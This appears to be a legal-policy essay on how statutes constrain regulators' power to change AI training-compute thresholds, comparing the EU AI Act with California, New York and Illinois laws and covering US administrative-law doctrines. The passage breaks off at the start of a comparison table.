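# How Statutes Can Limit a Regulator's Power to Change AI Capability Thresholds

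## What a legal AI threshold is and how it can be changed

A legal AI threshold is a line in a statute or regulation that determines which AI models or developers must follow a set of rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. Other fields use such rules too. The Federal Reserve, for instance, supervises US banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. For advanced AI, the quantity is usually training compute, the number of computing operations that go into training a model. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives the main thresholds as 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26, ten times higher,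 in two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Few people expect these thresholds to stay right for long, so somebody will have to change them. Lowering a compute threshold tightens the rules by bringing more models under them, while raising it loosens them. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are particularly worried that a threshold set high today to exempt them will be lowered later.

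### Counting operations

Training a model means running a vast number of small calculations that adjust its parameters, the numerical values that determine how it responds. Training compute is the total number of these calculations over the whole run. Most are floating-point operations, or FLOP. A computer's speed is measured in a similar-looking unit, but that unit counts operations per second. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching the EU threshold in a week would take more than 50,000 of these chips, and in practice many more, since chips rarely run at full speed.

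The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two ways to make the count. One multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. The other starts from the model. For many large language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens of training data therefore comes to about 5 × 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's newer H100 chips, at half their peak speed, would need nearly four months to train it. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%.

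People disagree more about what belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because developers fine-tune a finished model (train it further for particular tasks) so often that recounting each time would be a burden. The Commission counts fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer throws away. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A regulator can therefore tighten the rules without changing the threshold number by counting more kinds of computing. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

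### Why laws use compute, and what follows from crossing the line

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, for example whether it could give someone real help in making a biological weapon. A capability threshold is set at an ability of that kind, and compute thresholds are used as a substitute for it. Heim and Koessler justify the substitution on the grounds that more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability makes more serious misuse possible. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk.

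Compute has the advantage of convenience, which matters a lot in law. A developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists. Cloud providers can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. It is also harder to game than a capability test. A developer can make a model do badly on a test, but cutting compute generally produces a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $70 million, so a threshold at that level exempts most start-ups and universities.

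For these reasons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Bommasani and colleagues likewise advise against using compute alone. This seems right, and if crossing the compute threshold led only to a closer look, changing the threshold would matter fairly little.

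Crossing a threshold brings legal duties as well as closer scrutiny. A developer has more at stake in a change to the threshold when those duties are heavier. A developer over the EU threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The California and New York laws are lighter. They require incident reports and transparency reports that include risk assessments, and they protect whistleblowers. Some bills would go further than the EU rules and require government approval before a model's release.

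### Why a later change hurts open-weight developers most

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an open-weight model as one whose weights, the main part of its parameters, are publicly available for download. Some of these models are also open source in the fuller sense, with their training data and code released, but many are not. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI helped to write, lists several benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny of developers' claims, cheaper research, use on private data that cannot leave a building, and less concentration of power in a few firms.

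They also describe release as irreversible. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models "come with no undo button". Once the weights are out, the developer cannot see who is using them or for what, and users can remove the safeguards by further training.

The thresholds also matter to open-weight developers, because their best models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

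Suppose a country has a threshold of 10^26 operations, with duties like those in the EU, and a developer trains the model from the earlier calculation, at 5 × 10^25. This is half the threshold, so even a 30% error in the estimate would not bring the model near it. The developer has no duties to the regulator and publishes the weights. A year later the regulator lowers the threshold to 10^25, and the model's training compute is now five times the threshold even though the model hasn't changed.

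A closed developer in this position can restrict access, add monitoring, or switch the model off until the tests are done. The open-weight developer can evaluate the model, report the incidents it hears about, and take down its own download page. But it cannot recall or secure copies that others already have, and it cannot add a safeguard that users are unable to remove. If the regulator reads the duties strictly, the developer may be in breach from the first day with no way to comply.

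Lowering the threshold can also disrupt the developer's next model. Developers reserve chips and fix budgets before a large run begins, which is why the Commission expects them to estimate their compute in advance. Suppose the same developer is two months into another four-month run of the same size when the threshold drops. It has already used about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so stopping early would not bring the model below the new threshold. The developer can take on the duties, at a cost it didn't plan for, or abandon a run whose chip rental comes to roughly $35 million at Heim and Koessler's rates. A closed developer would face the same costs, but it could still sell access to the finished model while keeping control of it. The new duties may prevent an open-weight developer from releasing the model in the form it intended.

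The example is invented, but some real models fall just below these thresholds. Epoch AI lists Llama-3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, among those trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations, so a modest cut in the EU threshold could bring it within scope. An open-source model that crossed the EU threshold could also lose an exemption. The Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk, which the compute threshold is used to identify.

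A statute can ease some of this with a transitional clause that exempts models already released. The exemption would reduce safety only slightly, since new duties would not bring back copies already distributed. It would not help a developer in the middle of a training run unless the clause also covered training that had already begun.

### What the two sides want

Open-weight developers want a threshold that later officials cannot change at will. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so developers need to know which rules will apply afterwards. Even developers who trust the current regulator have reason to want this limit, because that regulator's promises do not bind a successor.

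Safety advocates want a threshold that changes as the risk changes. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a model well under today's threshold may soon match one that was over it. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's ability as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would. Sexton concludes that any statutory definition should be dynamic and, ideally, based on capability. Bommasani and colleagues want mechanisms for changing the metric as well as the number.

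Irreversibility is also a strong argument for this side. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse a release. A law that catches up only after a dangerous model is public comes too late. Tse and colleagues accept this implication, even with an open-weight developer among the contributors, and hold that the capability levels that trigger action before release should be more cautious for open-weight models than for closed ones. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about models that nobody has released yet, and much less about models already in circulation.

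It is also unclear whether a well-run threshold would move up or down. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, but an unchanged threshold covers more developers every year as chips get cheaper and training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted the first model above 10^26 in February 2025 and projected around 30 notable ones by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80, but the count rose in every scenario. Lobbying over the EU threshold has been for loosening it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated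 regulatory threshold a looming test*. An open-weight developer therefore has reason to fear both that officials will lower the threshold and that they will fail to raise it.

### Statute, regulation and four drafting questions

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and only the legislature can change it unless the statute gives that power to someone else. A regulation is a binding rule that an executive body makes under a power a statute gives it. Lawyers call this delegated rulemaking. The executive body can usually act faster than a legislature, but only within the limits of that power.

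California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a fixed threshold and an adjustable one in a single definition. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill would at first have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From January 2027, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set the number of operations. But the $100 million minimum would have stayed in the statute, so the Division could not have extended the law to cheaper models by lowering the number of operations. Before SB 53 passed, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust that bill's scope by regulation.

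A number printed in a statute is not necessarily safe from officials, though. The EU's 10^25 appears in the AI Act itself, and the same article empowers the Commission to amend it through a delegated act, a kind of EU regulation. To see how exposed a developer is, one has to read the power to amend along with the number, and ask four things about it:

- Who may change the threshold? It could be the legislature alone, an agency, or a single official.
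- In which direction? A power might run both ways, or allow loosening and forbid tightening.
- By what procedure? The regulator might simply publish a new figure, or might first have to take public comments or win a vote in the legislature.
- On what proof? The statute might leave the matter to the regulator's judgement. It might instead require evidence, for example of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

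The EU AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the thresholds by delegated act when a change is necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". This power is flexible, and its standard of proof is loose. To escape the duties that come with exceeding a threshold, a developer must show that its model poses no systemic risk, and it remains bound by those duties while the Commission decides. But this burden of proof concerns the treatment of a single model and doesn't restrain the Commission when it changes a threshold for everyone.

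The four answers can also offset one another. A regulator with wide discretion is less of a threat to open-weight developers if it can only loosen the threshold, and a strict standard of proof matters less if the legislature has to approve every change. A legislature can always amend its own statute, so every design makes a change harder without ruling it out.

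## Writing the number into statute

The simplest way to limit a regulator's power over a threshold is to write the number into the statute, so that changing it requires a new law. California, New York and Illinois have all done this with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The case for a fixed number

The main advantage of fixing the number in statute is predictability, since a developer can estimate its compute before training starts. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer plans a run of 7 × 10^25. Even if the run turns out 30% bigger than planned, the total is 9.1 × 10^25 and the law does not apply. The developer can then publish the weights knowing that no agency can later bring the model under the law by lowering the threshold.

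A fixed number is also easy to enforce in court. Whether a training run exceeded 10^26 operations depends mostly on how many chips were used, for how long and how intensively, whereas deciding whether a model poses a catastrophic risk means weighing conflicting expert testimony. A developer that stayed under the threshold and kept good records should be able to prove it, and a regulator that expects this has little reason to bring a case.

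Another argument for a statutory threshold is that bringing new companies under a law is a political choice, and legislators answer to voters for it in a way that agency staff do not. An abandoned draft of SB 53 would have required California's Attorney General to report on dangers from smaller developers, but would have barred extending the law to them without new legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, describes that route as "much longer, albeit more democratic" than the EU's, where officials can designate a smaller model directly.

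Few people have defended the fixed number at length. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* comes close, crediting SB 53's figures with "a clear and narrow scope", but it also recommends that the state keep updating them. The design came more from bargaining. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists several changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns, including removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's scope. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill at that stage, and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless amended.

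### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition, which the California Department of Technology reprints on its page about the law, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Because the legislature fixed part of the counting method along with the number, officials have less room to tighten the rules by counting more operations. They still have some, since it is unclear, for example, whether computing used to generate synthetic training data belongs to the "original training run".

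A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute, so coverage begins when training starts. The definition appears to leave out people who modify someone else's model. A person who downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars has a frontier model, but has used far fewer than 10^26 operations. This matters for open-weight developers, who release weights in large part so that others can freely modify them.

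Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Legislators raised this figure from $100 million while the bill was in progress. The revenue test, which measures the company instead of the model, is a little less predictable than the compute test. A fast-growing company that starts a training run in November and releases the model in February may not know at the start which duties it will face.

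The legislature expected these definitions to age. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update them. It has to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with any definition in a federal law or regulation as far as SB 53's purposes allow
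- input from academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community
- how far people can determine, before they train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover them, with a preference for earlier answers
- how complicated that determination is, with a preference for simpler ones
- whether outsiders can verify it without relying on the developer.

Most of this should please open-weight developers. The Act names them among the people the Department must hear from, and the last three factors all favour a plain number over a judgement about danger. The Department's task is also to keep the law focused on frontier models rather than extend it to every model that might do harm. The legislature knew that this left a gap. In a finding that the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, it accepted that models from smaller companies or from behind the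 frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

If a federal agency adopted a definition with a threshold of 10^25, the Department would have to recommend the same definition unless it conflicted with the purposes of SB 53. A federal regulator could therefore influence what California's legislators are asked to pass. They could still refuse, since an update takes effect only if the Legislature adopts it, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

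The Department does not seem to have published its first recommendation as of early December 2026, but it has until January 1. It took public comments on the three definitions until June 1. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, listed no filing as of August.

### New York and Illinois

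New York eventually adopted the same figures, but the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 had a different scope. According to CSIS, that version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and also cheaper distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. CSIS traces the distillation clause to concern over DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released that January. It also notes that the clause would have missed small, powerful models made by other techniques.

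Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They dropped the distillation clause and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, replaced the compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test. New York therefore changed the law's scope before it took effect. An agency cannot change a number written into a statute, but a governor and legislature who agree can change it in a few months.

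The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), puts both figures in the definitions and gives nobody the power to change them. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that may make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider new reporting and publication requirements. The office can therefore add to covered developers' duties and perhaps settle doubts about which computing counts. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the law.

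According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely mirrors the California and New York laws. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same two figures. The state's emergency management agency can charge fees, decide the form of filings and accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, but none of these powers allows it to change the figures. The bill also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so an Illinois city council could not set a lower threshold.

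| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
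| Agency power over the figures | None | None, but a general power to make implementing rules | None |
| Advice to the legislature | Yearly, first due by January 1, 2027, with five listed factors | Yearly from 2028, no listed factors | Yearly from 2029, no listed factors |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws, endorses mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a reasonable defence of the duties, which let each company write and revise its own safety framework. It is harder to apply to the laws' scope, because all three states set a rigid threshold that only the legislature can update, even though the threshold is the part of the law most exposed to technical change.

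### What a court does with a number in a statute

*Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (*UARG*), a 2014 US Supreme Court decision on air pollution, is the best guide to whether New York's office could still use its general rulemaking power to change the 10^26 threshold.

The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or substantially alter a facility that could emit more than 250 tons a year of an air pollutant, or 100 tons for some types of facility. Congress chose those figures with ordinary pollutants in mind. Carbon dioxide is emitted in far larger quantities, so when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that the permit rules also applied to greenhouse gases, it estimated that permit applications would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. The EPA responded by raising the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons, 400 times the main statutory figure.

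The Court did not allow it. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that an agency may not pursue policy goals by "rewriting unambiguous statutory terms", and a number is about as unambiguous as a term can be. Four of the nine justices disagreed on this point. Justice Stephen Breyer argued that the Act should be read to include an unwritten exception for small sources, since Congress had plainly meant to regulate large ones.

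Writing the number into statute strongly protects an open-weight developer. The EPA lost in *UARG* even though it was trying to spare small businesses from a result that Congress never intended. An agency that lowered a statutory threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 so that it could regulate more companies would have a weaker case. *UARG* involved a federal agency, and state courts apply their own administrative law, but they also strike down regulations that contradict the statute.

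The decision also blocks helpful changes. The EPA wanted to loosen a threshold, and the Court held that only Congress could. If the 10^26 threshold came to cover hundreds of unremarkable models, New York's office would likewise be unable to raise it. The state's attorney general, who may sue over violations but does not have to, could leave the smaller developers alone, but the next attorney general could reverse that choice.

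*UARG* also shows a limit to this protection, because a statute's reach can change while its number stays the same. The Court kept the 250-ton figure but read the words next to it more narrowly, so that greenhouse gases alone no longer triggered the permit requirement. A broader reading could extend a statute's reach in the same way. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on a training run and as much again on generating synthetic data for it. If New York's office ruled that both count, and a court agreed that this was a fair reading of "computing for the original training run", the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 and the law would apply. A legislature that wants to keep the threshold fixed should define what counts toward it as carefully as it sets the number.

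### Drift

The main objection to a fixed number is that it gradually stops identifying the models it was meant to cover. Carnegie Endowment (2025), reviewing state bills, warns that a threshold can cover development that is nowhere near the frontier while missing smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

Efficiency is the easier half to calculate. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, and the compute needed for it halves every h months, then after t months it takes

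C(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/h)

The Reason Foundation assumes that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 16 months. A capability that first took 10^26 operations, the threshold in the statute, would take 2.5 × 10^25 after 32 months, so a developer could reproduce a former frontier model without any duties under the law.

The 16-month figure is probably too slow. It goes back to work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI, published in 2020, on image-recognition systems built between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the halving time was about eight months, with a plausible range of roughly five to 14. The difference is large when it compounds:

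| Time elapsed | Compute needed if it halves every 16 months | Compute needed if it halves every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 32 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 48 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, the compute needed for a capability that began at California's threshold falls below the EU's lower threshold in a little over two years. Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

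Efficient training can also exempt a leading company's own models. The duties in these statutes apply to frontier models, so a covered developer that builds a better model with less than 10^26 operations does not have to produce a transparency report for it. This is a realistic possibility. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

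Meanwhile, ordinary models are approaching the threshold as developers use more compute. The Assembly committee's analysis cites projections that the largest training runs would use about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030, which implies a tenfold increase every two years from 2026. A developer that trained a model with 10^25 operations in 2026 and kept pace with this growth would reach 10^26 in 2028. The law would then treat it as a frontier developer, even though it would be no closer to the frontier than before.

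It is hard to know how far this has gone. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's database had three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That is well short of the pace Epoch AI projected in 2025. But none of the three is from Google or Anthropic, so the count is probably low partly because companies do not publish their compute. This is a problem for a law whose threshold is supposed to be easy to check. A regulator can demand the figures, but it first has to suspect that a developer has exceeded the threshold.

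Open-weight models whose developers have released the necessary numbers are still below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10^25, so a successor with 2.6 times the compute would reach the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, from the end of the same year, is much further below it. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so its main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek would need to use 30 times as much compute to reach 10^26, which would take about three years at the growth rate above.

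Neither model is recent, but in capability the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. DeepSeek came close to the closed models with a small fraction of the statutory compute threshold. Efficiency drift is therefore most serious for open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo. Open-weight developers might see this as the main advantage of a fixed number, while safety advocates might see it as the main flaw.

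Rising budgets are the bigger danger for the open-weight developer, though the danger is mild for now. A small company that crosses 10^26 without $500 million in revenue only has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents. But the duties could grow even if the number stays the same. In November 2026, separately from the Department of Technology's review, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing, and authority for California to order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. If the Legislature applied the shutdown requirement to open-weight models, their developers could not comply for copies already downloaded, and a threshold frozen at 10^26 would not help developers above it.

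## Letting a regulator change the number by rulemaking

A number fixed in statute goes out of date because only the legislature can correct it. The obvious remedy is to let an executive body change the threshold by regulation. Open-weight developers object that a regulator with the power to update a threshold can usually lower it.

### The case for delegation

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, makes the case for rulemaking in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Passing a statute is slow and costly, and the attempt can fail at many stages. Agencies can issue more rules than Congress can, make them more detailed, and revise them more easily. They can also build expertise in a narrow field, which congressional offices rarely have the time or money to do.

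The Institute's main historical example is US export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s the government defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually speed in those units stopped being a useful measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The episode supports delegation, since a fixed number would have failed sooner, though the power to change the number did not make up for a bad metric. It should also reassure open-weight developers a little, since the pressure was to loosen the rules.

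An expert body can also weigh several reasons together when deciding whether to move a threshold. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. They think it should fall more slowly, or even rise, if AI helps defenders more than attackers or if society gets better at coping with misuse. Regulators also set thresholds partly out of caution, because they don't yet know which models are dangerous. As they learn that some covered models are harmless, they should raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler want someone to re-examine it at least every couple of months, which no legislature is likely to do.

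Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo (2025) go further in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, calling updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They also warn that a threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. A regulator who controls only the number would struggle to fix this, because raising the number exempts more harmless models but also misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. To fix both errors, the regulator would also need power to change the metric, which would worry open-weight developers much more than power over the number alone.

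Delegation reduces democratic legitimacy, as the Institute accepts, and several legal challenges that can defeat a regulation don't work against a statute. The Institute prefers a compromise in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency fills in and updates the technical details.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had roughly this structure. It defined a category of dangerous general-purpose models in words and told the Department of Commerce to set the technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the department set them, the order used 10^26 operations as a placeholder. The department proposed a reporting rule with the same figure in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. An executive order is a weak basis for delegation because the next president can revoke it immediately.

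### Notice and comment, step by step

A federal agency with statutory power over a threshold would normally have to use notice and comment, the procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, to change it, for example to lower it from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

1. The agency publishes the proposed change in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, along with its legal authority for making it. Courts also expect it to disclose the main data behind the proposal.
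2. Anyone may send in comments, usually for a month or two. An open-weight developer could submit evidence that models of 5 × 10^25 operations add little marginal risk.
3. The agency considers the comments and answers the significant ones in writing.
4. It publishes the final rule with its reasons, and waits at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. The final rule may differ from the proposal, but only in ways that commenters could reasonably have anticipated. An agency that proposed 10^25 would be in trouble if it settled on 10^23.
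5. Anyone whom the rule harms can ask a court to set it aside.

If the rule is economically significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, also reviews its costs and benefits. That gives an open-weight developer another set of officials to persuade, though they answer to the president.

Courts have developed fairly demanding standards for an agency's reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because the agency had not explained why it didn't just require airbags. A court could reject a change to an AI threshold on similar grounds if developers had proposed exempting models whose weights were already public and the agency ignored the idea.

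*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) also gives developers limited protection. An agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. If people have seriously relied on the old policy, the agency must give a more detailed justification. A developer that released weights or reserved chips because it was under the threshold has a good claim to have relied on that threshold. The agency would have to address that claim, but it could still decide that the risk mattered more.

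*Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) also protects developers, because it bars agencies from making retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly allowed it. An agency that lowered the threshold in June could not normally punish a developer for having published weights in March without a safety evaluation. It might still be able to require incident reports on that model from June onwards, since a duty about future conduct is not retroactive just because it concerns an old model.

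Courts are least useful for deciding exactly where to set the number, which is the question developers care about most. In *Cassell v. FCC* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington followed its usual practice of accepting the line an agency draws unless it is patently unreasonable. A developer might show that the agency had misread its data or ignored an obvious alternative, but it would have little chance of persuading a judge that 3 × 10^25 was a better figure than 10^25.

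Notice and comment therefore guarantees developers warning, a chance to comment in writing and a reasoned response. The agency can still lower a threshold when almost every comment opposes the change, as long as its reasons are sound. If a developer challenges the rule in court, the rule usually stays in force unless a judge suspends it, and a developer with a finished model has to decide whether to publish the weights before it knows the outcome. Even if the developer wins, the agency can often adopt the same threshold again with a better explanation.

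### Changing the number without notice

An agency may skip notice and comment for "good cause" if the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It may also shorten or waive the normal 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. The Department of Commerce waived this wait in October 2023 for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

*Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives national security emergencies and the prevention of widespread flight disruption as examples of good cause. The exception can also become routine. For decades the Department of Agriculture relied on it to issue weekly limits on crop sales, because it could not predict weather and markets more than a month ahead. An AI regulator might likewise argue that it cannot predict new capabilities far enough ahead.

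For open-weight models, giving notice of a lower threshold could cause some of the harm the rule is meant to prevent. If an agency announces in March that it plans to lower the threshold in September, a developer with a model between the old and new figures has a strong incentive to publish the weights before September, and nobody can undo the release. Courts have let agencies skip notice for price controls under the "good cause" exception because sellers who knew that controls were coming would raise their prices first. Courts generally read the exception narrowly, and an agency would need evidence of a serious danger. But the argument for skipping notice is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers of closed models could still restrict access after the rule took effect.

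Congress created notice and comment by statute, so it can shorten the process for threshold changes, remove it, or let the agency take comments after a rule is in force. It could also require full notice and comment for tightening a threshold and keep the faster process for loosening one. That would help open-weight developers a lot, but it would also create an incentive to rush out models whenever the agency proposed a change.

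### How much freedom the courts leave an agency

Two recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier to challenge federal regulations, but neither does much to stop an agency from lowering a compute threshold if Congress has clearly allowed it.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference, under which courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the difference with a case about "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that this phrase in an energy efficiency statute covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department.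 Today it would probably choose the reading it thought more faithful to the statute, and the manufacturers might win.

The equivalent for AI would be a law that applied to "frontier models" but did not specify who could define the term. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* cited rules for AI development as an example of what courts would now control. The Institute thinks she probably overstated the effect, because the decision still lets agencies define a term if Congress has expressly told them to. An instruction to set and update a compute threshold would be clear enough, but it might not let the agency switch to another metric. A developer worried that a regulator might later use its power in new ways therefore has reason to prefer a grant limited to the number.

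The major questions doctrine requires "clear congressional authorization" before an agency can claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a rule on power plant emissions. In the Institute's hypothetical example, a licensing law lets an agency define frontier models by "technical conditions". The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then tries to add a capability threshold after a new kind of AI reaches advanced capabilities with very little compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress had never clearly approved that expansion.

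That would be a surprising change in the kind of test the agency used. A cut from 10^26 to 10^25 under an express power to change the number is much harder to challenge. The doctrine might matter again if the agency lowered the number to 10^22 and so required thousands of small companies to obtain licences, because a court could doubt that Congress had meant to allow anything so broad.

An older rule, the nondelegation doctrine, requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle." The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it in only two decisions, both from 1935. The Court kept the existing test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), though some commentators had expected a stricter one. A statute that told an agency to set a threshold with public safety in mind would very likely meet that test. None of these three doctrines binds state agencies.

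### Broad and narrow grants of power

An open-weight developer's exposure depends a great deal on the wording of the regulator's power to change the threshold. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, drafted a model federal bill in 2024 that grants this power very broadly. The final text of California's SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), grants it much more narrowly. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, which contains the 10^25 threshold, falls between the two.

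| | Center for AI Policy's model bill | SB 1047, final text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
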